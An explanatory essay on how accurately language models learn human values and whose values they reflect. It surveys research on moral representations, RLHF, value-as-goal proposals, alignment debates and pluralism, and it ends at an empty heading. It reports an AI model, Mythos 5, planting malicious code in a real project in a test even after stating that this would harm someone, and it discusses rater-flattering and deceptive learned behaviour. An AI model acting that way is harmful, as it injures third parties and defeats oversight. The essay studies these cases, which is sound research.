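# How accurate are language models' learned concepts of human values, and whose values are they?

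## What it means for a language model to have a concept of human values

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. To generate text, software picks one, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. Human writing is full of praise, blame, advice and arguments about what matters, so a network that predicts it well has to learn a lot about what people value. A model's learned value concept is whatever it has absorbed that lets it predict or judge what people value.

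A language model's concept of human values matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, because some proposals would use that concept as a system's goal. Errors in the concept would then be errors in the goal, and if it reflects some people's values more than others', the system would favor those people. The concept's accuracy and whose values it reflects are largely empirical questions, but the answers depend on what "having" a concept means and how researchers measure it.

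### Pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. No one labels what the text describes as morally right or wrong. But suppose a forum post describes a father reading his daughter's diary, and the replies turn angry. To predict those replies, the network needs some internal representation of the betrayal. It also needs some representation of who is writing, since a parenting manual and a teenager's blog treat the same act differently. A base model, which has only been pretrained, can therefore continue text from many moral standpoints without settling on one.

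*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of moral concepts in seven base models and their seven post-trained counterparts, all open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. It used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers fed the models short scenarios and recorded their activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads. For example, subtracting the average activations for other scenarios from the average for loyalty scenarios gives a loyalty direction in the space of activations. The researchers then ran Reddit posts through the models and checked whether posts that human readers had labelled as being about loyalty lay further along that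 direction. Labelled posts did lie further along the matching direction for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, so the separation existed before post-training. It was modest at the low end, where the reported minimum is a direction that ranks a matching post above a comparison post 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Post-training turns the text-continuer into an assistant. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Training on preferences follows, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.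 The language model then trains to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the model as it stood before this stage),

where β sets how dearly it pays for drifting away from its starting point in pursuit of a higher score.

Developers also write down what they want in a constitution, a set of principles that they use to train a model or judge its behaviour. OpenAI calls its constitution the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a document meant mainly for human readers, which sets out intended behaviour that the company's models do not yet fully match. One reason OpenAI gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

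Models seem to acquire moral concepts in pretraining, and post-training seems to select from these and reshape them. Yu and colleagues found that post-training altered the moral directions but did not create them. It sharpened the direction for care in Llama-3.1-8B and blurred the directions for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took on 550 value-laden questions during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so early. When Llama-3-3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, the probability that it took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. The same model moved towards supporting immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic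 set of task instructions. Preference training afterwards usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express almost the same values, though one algorithm still raised support for climate action by 0.27. When the researchers built answer pairs that did differ in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

What a model learns in pretraining partly survives post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models that were pretrained on different accounts of AI and then given identical post-training. The models trained on favourable accounts still behaved better than the baselines after post-training. The experiment concerns how AI systems behave rather than what people value, but it is evidence against the idea that post-training determines everything about a model.

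### Four senses of "having the concept"

A claim that a model understands human values can refer to any of four abilities, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

In the least demanding sense, a language model has a concept of people's values if it can predict how they would answer questions about them. An anthropologist can do this for a village without sharing its values. Pretraining develops this skill directly. A base model that correctly completes "most people in this town think divorce is" shows that it knows the town's views, without revealing whether it has any of its own.

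Judging a case is a different task, in which the model gives its own verdict, ideally for reasons that bear on the case. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for concentrating on whether a model's verdict matches the expected one, and for using scenarios in which the morally relevant features are already identified. Their method scores whether a model can find those features, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a coherent judgment and notice when it needs more information. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses a related distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral performance (acceptable outputs) and moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). A model that copies the surface of moral reasoning will pass a test of performance. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) provides some evidence of such copying.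 It found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, at which people argue from general principles, regardless of the model's size or the prompt. In some of the 13, the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

In a third sense, a model has a concept if researchers can find a pattern of activations inside the network that corresponds to it and show that changing the pattern changes the output. Yu and colleagues found such patterns for moral foundations. When they added a foundation's direction to a running model's activations, its answers on a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In *BACH-V* (2026), steering a model's value representations changed its judgments of concrete events and its decisions, but had no significant effect on how it interpreted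 values described in the abstract. Researchers may therefore be able to change how a model applies a concept without being able to change how it defines that concept.

Finally, a model may have the concept but not act on it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated replays of a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real stranger's software project. The researchers inserted into the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm someone, but it still went ahead in every sample with all 16 pieces in place.

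A model's correct answers about harm are weak evidence of how it will behave. This limits what we can conclude from research on models' values, because most of that research consists of asking models questions.

### Making the learned concept a goal

If knowing what people value does not make a system act on that knowledge, one could try to connect the two by hand. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes how this might work for a hypothetical system that learns roughly as a brain does. Byrnes thinks the plan is probably irrelevant to very different designs. One part of the system, the world-model, produces thoughts, and another, the value function, scores each thought as attractive or unattractive. Plans are thoughts too, so the system carries out the plans that score well.

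Byrnes introduces the idea with a person whose greatest idol announces that the moon is wonderful. The person falls for the moon, and might then collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose any villain who planned to blow it up. Nobody had to teach these behaviours one by one. They all follow from a high value on a single concept that turns up inside many different thoughts. Doing the same with "human flourishing" would take four steps:

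1. Train the system, perhaps sealed off from the outside world, until it has met enough human language to have learned what people mean by "human flourishing".
2. Find the activations that go with the concept, for example by playing videos in which a character speaks the words and recording which parts of the network respond. Then study those activations further to confirm that they stand for the right thing.
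3. Edit the value function so that these activations receive a very high value. Everything else could start at zero, or its old value could fade gradually.
4. Let planning follow. A plan that involves people flourishing now scores well, and useful intermediate steps, such as recharging a battery, acquire some value of their own because they lead there.

Byrnes means the word "mediocre" seriously, and does not know whether the result would be good, only that it might plausibly be better than the present state of the world. The activations in step 2 might represent someone saying "human flourishing" in a video. Even the right activations would represent what Byrnes calls a "not-terribly-coherent bundle of pattern-match associations", which might, for instance, count against people who wished to become something other than human. The intermediate aims in step 4 could come to compete with the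 original one. The concept might also split into parts as the system meets new situations, and the plan gives nobody control over which part the system would keep. Byrnes rejects the common worry that the system would deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would assess any plan for self-deception by its current values, which give little weight to a false belief in flourishing.

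Byrnes chooses flourishing over a more careful target because he wants a concept that the system can match against recognisable situations. "What humanity would want on ideal reflection" doesn't meet this requirement, since hardly anyone could tell whether a given scenario qualified. "I am being helpful and open to correction" has a different problem. To find its activations, developers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and pretence looks the same from the outside.

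Seth Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, groups Byrnes's plan with others that choose a goal from what a system has already learned. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to build a goal by rewarding examples of good behaviour, but it leaves uncertain what the system took them to be examples of. Herd would let the system learn its representations by whatever method works best and then choose one of them as the goal. He compares the two approaches to two ways of teaching an alien what kindness is. A teacher could show the alien many kind acts and hope that it doesn't settle on a neighbouring idea, such as charity. A teacher who could read its mind could instead wait until it thought of kindness and then tell it that this was the concept they meant.

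Herd's family of approaches includes two others. John Wentworth, who has also argued that models may learn human values simply by learning to predict the world, proposes finding a network's internal search process and pointing it at the learned concept. The other approach is to build an agent around a language model and state its goal in plain words. In reply to a commenter, Herd grants that RLHF also selects a goal from what the model has learned, but a badly specified one, something like "do things people like in these contexts". Herd also distinguishes setting a goal from suggesting one. A parent who tells a child that hitting is wrong can only suggest, whereas an engineer could edit the connections that give the idea its motivational force. By that standard, giving an agent a written goal looks like suggesting one, because the sentence has only the force that earlier training gave to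 instructions.

Herd does not trust current models to understand "human flourishing" in every context and leans towards the narrower aim of doing what the user means and checking first. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions rather than pursue that goal autonomously. A system built on Byrnes's proposal would pursue flourishing as it understood it, so any defect in that understanding would directly affect its plans.

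### From what people value to what a test measures

A proxy is a measurable or learnable stand-in for what one really wants, and it can diverge from it. Several proxies lie between human values and a published score for a language model. People say and write some of what they value, developers sample and label some of what people write, a model learns something from that sample, and a test measures something about what the model learned.

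What people write is an imperfect record of what they value. They conceal unpopular opinions and exaggerate admirable ones. They write at length about scandals but hardly at all about the ordinary decency they rely on, and many write nothing that ends up online. Yu and colleagues note that English-centred text can skew models towards the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations.

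Sampling and labelling reflect the developers' choices of sources, languages and raters. Sometimes the sample does not record human opinion. The neutrality that models learned from WildChat probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in those conversations, and Alpaca is machine-written by design. Labelling can also remove minority views. If 55% of a group gives one answer and the dataset keeps only that answer, the model isn't trained on what the other 45% said.

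Training can distort an accurate sample of people's values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which two groups, such as supporters of the two main parties, give different majority answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven known proportions and trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on the mixtures in five ways. On questions in the training set, the models' answers favoured the better-represented group more than the training data did. When a model reasoned before answering, its answers returned close to the proportion in the data. On questions outside the training set, the models leaned the same way, but less strongly. A modest imbalance among raters could therefore become a large one in the model, and a developer who checked only the data would not see the increase.

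Finally, the test itself can introduce error, because a model may respond to how the test looks. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, kept moral dilemmas fixed and varied only how the model learned a person's demographic identity. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the model had to infer the identity instead of reading it from a label, and the models' safety ranking changed. The shift remained when models inferred the identity correctly, so mistaken inference does not explain it. A benchmark that always included the label would have made those models look fairer than they were.

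Each kind of error needs a different remedy. Recruiting more varied raters doesn't reduce amplification in training, and a better test only makes the description of the model more accurate. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model has learned what people value, because tests compare the model with what people say, which is only indirect evidence of their values.

### Three yardsticks

Studies of models' values mostly report one of three quantities, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

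The simplest measure is agreement with the majority verdict. Researchers take the answer that most people gave to each question and count how often the model gives the same one. A model that always answers "acceptable" gets a perfect score on an act whether 60 or 99 people in 100 call it acceptable. Liu and colleagues use a version that compares two groups. Among the model's answers that match either group's majority, they calculate the share that match the first group's. A score of 0.5 means that the model matches the two groups equally often, whether it matches each on half of the questions or each on only a handful and neither on the rest.

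Correlation with survey averages measures how closely a model's ratings rise and fall with people's. If, on a ten-point scale of acceptability, people give three acts average ratings of 3, 5 and 7 and a model gives them 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 because the order and relative spacing match. Yet the model is more permissive about two of the acts, and its ratings of the most and least acceptable acts are half as far apart. Averages also hide disagreement, since a mean of 5.5 can come from a population in which everyone gives a middling rating or from one split evenly between 1 and 10.

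The remaining method compares the model's whole distribution of answers with the human one. Researchers estimate the model's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, or by asking it the same question many times, and then compute the distance between the two distributions. A common measure is the share of answers that would have to change for them to match. If people split 60 to 40 and the model always gives the majority answer, the distance is 0.4. It would be zero if the model also split 60 to 40. On ordered scales, some measures also count how far each answer would have to move, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" adds less to the distance than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". A small distance is called distributional alignment. Unlike majority agreement, this method takes minority views into account, but a model can match the overall distribution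 while attributing the views to the wrong people.

A finding may depend on the measure used. Liu and colleagues checked for this by recomputing their results from full answer distributions, and they still found the amplification.

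## The case that models already understand human values well enough

The optimistic view is that a system trained to predict people will end up with a good concept of what they value, and that developers can then use that concept. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued for this in detail in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. In 2023 another AI researcher, Matthew Barnett, pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that one much-feared obstacle was smaller than expected. Neither concluded that alignment was solved, and Wentworth thought his own scenario would probably fail.

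### From predicting people to representing their values

Wentworth imagines a computer that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they might say or do, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about their values. But nothing in the simulation is marked as a value. Predictive power alone therefore isn't enough for an engineer who wants to make those values a system's goal. The engineer would also need a description of which patterns in the simulation to look for. "The hard part is pointing to the thing", Wentworth writes, and learning it is easier.

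A molecular simulation of a forest has no entry for "tree" either. Yet when researchers look inside neural networks trained on images, they find a single neuron, or a direction in the activations of a few neurons, that responds to trees, although no one designed it to. Because this happens across a fair range of network designs and datasets, Wentworth looks for the cause in the world rather than in the quirks of one network.

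He calls the cause natural abstraction. Most facts about a tree, such as the exact position of each molecule in its bark, make no difference to anything far away, because random disturbances in between wipe out their effects. A few facts do matter far away, such as the tree's presence, height and species. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises the information about a thing that matters at a distance, and if the summary stays much the same however one defines "at a distance". Real networks have too little capacity to track every molecule, so they need summaries, and good predictors should tend to learn the same ones.

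Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural concept, as "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, as one component of the information that the larger concept carries. One objection is that values are a jumble of instincts that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He answers that trees are also a jumble, a pile of "organic spaghetti code", and the concept of a tree is still natural. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Much of his doubt was about how to treat properties of things, as opposed to things, and some was about the whole framework.

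### Why bad feedback might help

Even a simple representation of values doesn't affect a system's behaviour until something connects the two. Suppose developers train the system on people's ratings of its actions. The ratings are a proxy for what people value, and a system that fitted them perfectly would learn what makes these particular raters give high marks, including their mistakes. Wentworth's hope depends on the ratings being noisy enough to be consistent with both "does what people value" and "pleases these raters". The system may then learn whichever is easier to use, which could be the first if pretraining has already supplied a simple representation of values. In that case, the system would be using its good model of values as a proxy for the flawed ratings.

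A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the noise helps. Suppose an ideal statistical learner starts out favouring the values concept over the "pleases these raters" concept by a million to one, because the values concept is so easy to reach, and the two give opposite verdicts in one case out of a hundred. If each rating agrees with the "pleases these raters" concept 90% of the time, the learner stops favouring the values concept after about 800 ratings. If the ratings agree with it only 60% of the time, this takes about 17,000 ratings. But noisier ratings also make it slower to rule out concepts that have nothing to do with values.

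So the data must be good enough to show the learner that values are relevant, but not good enough to reveal how the ratings were produced. "This window may not even exist", Wentworth conceded. He expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that a little data would reveal the difference. Developers might still find a good objective by trial and error, keeping the systems that seemed to do what people wanted, but this selects for systems that look right, whether or not they are. Wentworth considered this kind of deception, which need not be intentional, the most likely way for the plan to fail.

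He put the chance of success by this route at 10–20%, given a simple representation of values. Multiplying that by the 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long run, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The route is interesting despite the low odds because a system that pursued a basically correct model of human values could design its successor without compounding an error at each generation. However, nobody would know for certain that it had worked.

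Wentworth has since narrowed the claim. He now endorses the view that the *inputs* to human values, the things in the world that people care about, are natural abstractions, and he raised his odds on that to at least 85%. Liberty is one such input, since people may disagree about how much it matters and still recognise what the others are talking about. He became agnostic about whether values themselves are natural, mainly, he says, because they differ so much between cultures. This distinction bears on whose values a model learns, because a network could have every concept it needs to describe a dispute over liberty without containing any single answer to it.

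In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth says that natural abstraction accounts for most of his known disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about natural abstraction. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI system, but that he expected less overlap where a concept depends on the mind that holds it. One of his examples is "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment and an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He thinks human values depend on human minds in this way throughout.

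About a year and a half later, Wentworth answered that an AI system could have such a concept without using it for its own purposes. The human notion of "easy to understand" might still be a good summary for predicting humans. He added that he would first want a powerful system to do work closer to hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many concepts of this kind. By then he had also given up on part of the 2020 story. He does not expect today's training methods to reliably aim a system at any target its builders choose, and he hopes instead to redirect the system's internal search process. If he is right, feedback alone is unlikely to aim a system at a concept, even one it has learned well.

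### GPT-4 and the problem of specifying values

Barnett's argument is about a traditional worry that nobody could write down what they wanted in a form a machine could safely follow. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), Nate Soares warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". Yudkowsky had illustrated the worry with a person who wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares, who also worked at MIRI, used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods because Mickey's instruction left out everything else he cared about.

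GPT-4 does not usually make this sort of mistake. When asked about the burning building, it assumes that the mother should survive. Barnett claims that it can tell good outcomes from bad ones "with fidelity approaching an average human" and, just as important, that it does so openly. A system could understand values perfectly and still lie about them or keep silent, but people can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgment. Barnett proposes that a later model of this type could serve as the value function for another system by grading the results of that system's actions during training. He concludes that people who thought values were very hard to specify should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they did.

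Yudkowsky rejected the premise, writing that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes had always been a reason to expect difficulty in getting the right thing into a system's *preferences*, which is a different task from getting it into the system's predictions. On this view, progress on prediction is like progress on low-friction ball bearings for someone who hopes to build a perpetual motion machine, which would need them but was never held back by the lack of them. Another reply gives a reason to expect that a system could predict well and still have bad preferences. Training tends to correct false beliefs about physics or psychology because they make a system worse at its tasks, but nothing automatically corrects a bad preference, which need not make the system any worse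 at predicting the stars or the economy.

Barnett replied that his critics were refuting a claim he hadn't made. He had explicitly said that MIRI did not expect AI systems to misunderstand human values, and he agreed that getting a system to care about those values was a separate and possibly hard problem. He argued that MIRI had *also* treated building an explicit, usable value function as hard. As evidence, he cited a MIRI-associated text, which he takes to be Yudkowsky's, describing a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return the universe's true value. According to the text, having such a function would probably solve "the whole problem". A year later, Barnett stood by the substance of his argument but regretted wording that had made it easy to misread.

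The dispute over who predicted what is mostly irrelevant to how accurate GPT-4's judgments are. Barnett seems right that language models can do something new, since the programs of the mid-2010s, when Soares was writing, could not give sensible answers to everyday moral questions put in ordinary words. The critics are right that this ability doesn't show that a model is motivated to act on its answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 attacked even when it could state that someone would be hurt.

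One critic objected that a program could also dial a random number and ask whoever picked up what was good. That program would be as short as one that asks a language model, the critic argued, but nobody would call it progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone would be too slow, would know too little about the situation and might not follow the system's reasoning, whereas a language model can be part of the system and share everything it knows. This is a real advantage in speed and context, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is right. Another commenter joked that the program might end up asking the model what OpenAI's chief executive thinks is good. Whoever trains the model that acts as the value function does have a say in its answers.

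The more substantial disagreement is about how good a value function has to be. Barnett's standard was "about as good as humans". Matthew Gray, a critic in the same exchange, thought the necessary standard rises with a system's power. He argued that a good neighbour is not automatically a good judge or general, and that people have given little careful thought to what would make someone fit to rule the world. Barnett thought this fit poorly with the old examples, such as filling a cauldron, where knowing when to stop doesn't require superhuman moral judgment. For Soares, the hard part was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". Barnett presumed that ordinary people can do this, and argued that GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares denied that ordinary people can do it directly, or in a form that could be connected to a superintelligent optimiser, but he allowed that sufficiently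 careful people could do it indirectly.

Barnett accepts part of this. He thinks odd flaws might appear if a system optimised a human-level specification to the extreme, a case of Goodhart's law. He would rely on many roughly human-level systems to help with that later problem, and thinks the general strategy is more likely than not to work to his satisfaction. That estimate assumes someone also finds a way to make systems adopt the goals they are trained on, which several of his critics consider most of the problem.

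### What people value and what people say they value

A reader of Wentworth's 2020 argument raised a more damaging objection to the optimistic case. Even if an excellent predictor learns what people value, it will also learn what people *say* about values, in many versions, because groups such as priests, economists and paid raters talk about them differently. Feedback consists of what people say and do when asked for a rating, so one of these other concepts is likely to fit the feedback better than values do. The more of them the model has, the greater the chance that one of them fits best.

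Suppose a rater without medical training compares two answers about a drug and picks one that is confident but wrong over one that is hesitant but right. A system that had learned what the rater values, presumably getting well, would treat the rating as an error, while one that had learned what raters say would treat it as correct and predict the next rating better.

Wentworth called this objection a great explanation and said it was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if natural abstractions exist. He later confirmed that his 10–20% estimate came from much the same consideration. The objection therefore doesn't lower his estimate, which already accounts for it, but anyone who cites his argument as grounds for confidence leaves out his main reason for doubt.

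His and others' replies are only partly reassuring. Wentworth's rough test for a natural abstraction is whether people can pick up an idea from a few examples without a formal definition, and he thinks "human values" obviously passes. But passing the test doesn't show that anything matches the idea. Another participant pointed out that people can also grasp the idea of a perfectly fair voting system, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no ranked voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

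A second response is that a model would learn a concept of human values even if it were trained only to predict what people say. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting the mistakes students will make on it. Similarly, people often try to say what they would want if they were more consistent and thought harder, and a model that had worked out what that is could better predict their imperfect attempts to say it. This is a good reason to expect the concept to exist somewhere in a strong predictor, but no reason to expect that training on feedback would select it. The reader who raised the objection suggested temporarily removing the "what people say" concepts from the model, so that the values concept would be the best remaining fit, but did not expect this to work.

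Steven Byrnes, whose plan would attach a high value directly to a learned concept, doubts that the intended concept is simpler than the unintended one. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. But the second is tied to something the system can observe, whether the person gets annoyed, so Byrnes expects a system to learn it first. If he is right, noisy ratings won't help, because noise can only preserve an advantage that the intended concept already has.

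A model that had learned only what people say would still do very well on most tests. To find out whether a model has also learned what people care about, researchers need cases in which people's statements are a poor guide to it.

### Is a model's morality better than most people's?

In 2025 a commenter responding to Byrnes made a bolder version of the optimistic case, writing that a being with the morality of Claude Opus, Anthropic's largest model line at the time, would make a better ruler of the world than a randomly chosen human. The argument is that much of the morality that matters for alignment comes from culture and reasoning rather than instinct. For most of history people lived alongside slavery with little protest, and most people today eat meat despite the suffering involved. Concern for distant strangers owes a lot to writing and argument, which language models train on. On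 this view, the remaining task is to get models to act on the morality they can already articulate.

A second commenter made the more limited claim that, after a day of reflection on how the world should go, Byrnes would probably agree more with Claude 4 Opus than with most people. The commenter thought it 70% likely that much longer reflection would reverse the order, and that most people would end up closer to Byrnes than the model would, because humans share underlying emotional responses that they can keep consulting. The commenter also thought it would be a mistake to hand the future to a system as poorly aligned as Claude 4 Opus.

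Byrnes agrees that present language models are "basically fine" and thinks this is because they imitate human text. He expects that imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and perhaps move to designs that don't imitate people at all.

Neither commenter offered measurements. The claim that a model's morality is better than most people's is also in tension with the claim that it accurately reflects what people value. If a model gives animals more moral weight than nearly everyone does, it is a less accurate description of human values. It could still describe what people would value on reflection, but survey answers can't confirm that. And people who admire the model's views are judging them by their own, so their approval may partly show that the model resembles them.

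### What the optimists should expect to find

If the optimistic view is right, models should judge ordinary moral cases about as well as people do, including new cases that they could not have copied from their training data. Barnett offered to bet on this in 2023. Their judgments should also depend on the facts of each case, so rewording a question without changing the facts should rarely change the answer.

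Natural abstraction also predicts that models with different designs and training data should draw the boundaries of moral concepts in similar places. One of Wentworth's critics predicted that even for trees, two networks with different training would often differ in how much they classified a sapling, a petrified trunk or a plastic Christmas tree as a tree. Yu and colleagues found directions for all five moral foundations in each of seven base models. This fits the optimistic view but doesn't settle the dispute, because every model could have a direction for loyalty and still differ from the others in what it counts as loyalty.

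Cultural differences in values don't necessarily count against this position, as long as models know about them. A strong model should be able to predict how people in Egypt or Japan would answer a question, even if its own default answer sounds American. If it can't do this when asked directly, its concept of human values is incomplete. A model that predicts those answers correctly but still gives American ones by default does have the knowledge, and post-training has selected one version of it.

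The sharpest test is how a system behaves when raters reward a flattering answer over a true one, because the "what people say" objection and Wentworth's hope predict different behaviour there. A system that had connected the ratings to its concept of values would still tell the truth, but one that had learned to please raters would flatter them.

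## The case that the learned concept is partial, unstable or the wrong target

The tests that optimists propose only work if there is something definite for a model to be right about. Critics doubt that there is, for three reasons. Some argue that people's values differ too much for any single concept to describe them accurately, so whichever concept a model learns will favour someone. Others doubt that a model has a settled concept at all, because its answers depend on how the question is asked. Still others accept that a model might describe public opinion perfectly, but object that public opinion can be wrong.

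Each objection could hold without the others. Even a model that accurately represented everyone's values would have to act on some people's values over others' when they conflict. If everyone agreed, that problem would disappear, but a model whose verdicts changed with the wording would still be an unreliable guide to what they agreed on. And if its verdicts were consistent and matched the values everyone shared, they would still reproduce any mistakes in those values.

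### Whose values?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) asks which values, and whose, AI systems should align with. He separates this from the technical problem of getting any chosen values into a system reliably. Gabriel argues that having systems learn from people instead of from written principles doesn't avoid the question, as some researchers hope, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour the system learns from and whether to leave out people who are cruel or fanatical. The same applies to a concept learned from text, since a developer who trains a system on "what people value" has already chosen which people, and which of their writings.

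Averaging everyone's ratings can produce a result that hardly anyone wants. Suppose half of a model's users rate answer A at 10 and answer B at 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a bland answer C a 6. C wins with an average of 6, against 5 for A and B, although it is nobody's first choice. Sometimes that is a sensible compromise, but Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, warn that a model built this way may be "well-aligned to no one in particular". They add that developers often filter out examples on which raters disagree, which teaches a model to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

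### Three kinds of pluralism

If no single answer represents everyone, a model could represent several. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. For example, a user might ask, "Should I turn down a job abroad to look after my elderly mother?"

Under Overton pluralism, the model gives every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The model might explain that many people would put the duty to a parent first, that others would say a mother wants her child to have a life of their own, and that a sibling or paid carer might make the choice less stark. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "reasonable" if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. They call an answer "correct" only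 if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds accept it.

A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint the user specifies. If the user asks for a Confucian view, it might stress what children owe their parents, and if they ask for a utilitarian one, it would compare how each choice affects everyone's happiness.

The goal of distributional pluralism is distributional alignment. If 60% of people in a country would say "stay", a model that represents them should say "stay" in about 60 of every 100 conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the advice given to the user with the job offer would depend on chance.

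All of these kinds of pluralism still require someone to make choices. Developers or others must decide which answers are reasonable and which viewpoints users may steer a model towards. If they define "reasonable" generously, the model gives fringe views false equality with well-supported ones. Someone must also choose the population a distributional model should match, and there is no obvious choice for a general chatbot. Such a model also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Researchers have since worked on training models for particular kinds of pluralism. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

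Ordinary post-training seems to make a model's answers match the distribution of human answers less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 with survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. In every comparison, the post-trained version was further from the human distribution. For Gemma 7B and American answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. All these models are now several generations old.

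The three definitions also suit systems that answer questions more than systems that act. A system assigning one free hospital bed between two patients has to choose, so it can't just list the reasonable options. If it is steerable, whoever controls the settings chooses the values it acts on. It is then at least clear who chose them, which may not be clear with a single learned concept.

### Moral tests without an answer key

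Disagreement also makes a model's moral judgments hard to score. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable moral disagreement rules out a definitive "ground truth", or answer key, but most of the 69 papers they surveyed use one.

Their argument starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's claim that reasonable people can disagree about moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues think this holds for most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. To get a key, researchers have to combine the judgments of people who disagree. Different ways of combining them give different keys, there is no neutral way to choose, and the result may be inconsistent.

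Suppose three people are judging a joke about a colleague, and all agree that it was wrong if and only if it was both hurtful and uninvited. Ana thinks it was both, so she calls it wrong. Ben thinks it was hurtful but invited, and Cara thinks it was uninvited but harmless, so neither of them calls it wrong. By majority vote on each question, the joke was hurtful, uninvited and not wrong. Each person is consistent, but a model graded against the majority answers would have to contradict itself to get full marks.

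Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, the standard people in a diverse society hold one another to. A reasonable model would keep its verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike and make understandable mistakes. They accept that extreme cases may have a ground truth.

This is a better test for contested questions, but it still needs an answer key to define the range of acceptable verdicts. Agreement scores can still reveal important disagreements, such as when a model approves of an act that 98% of people from many backgrounds condemn. The argument is strongest against treating a 55% majority's view as the right answer and all other views as noise.

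*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the same moral features in a case after changes that should make no moral difference. The test does not measure correctness, so a model could pass while being consistently wrong. Inconsistent answers, however, would raise doubts about whether the model had a settled view to assess.

### Is there a settled concept to score?

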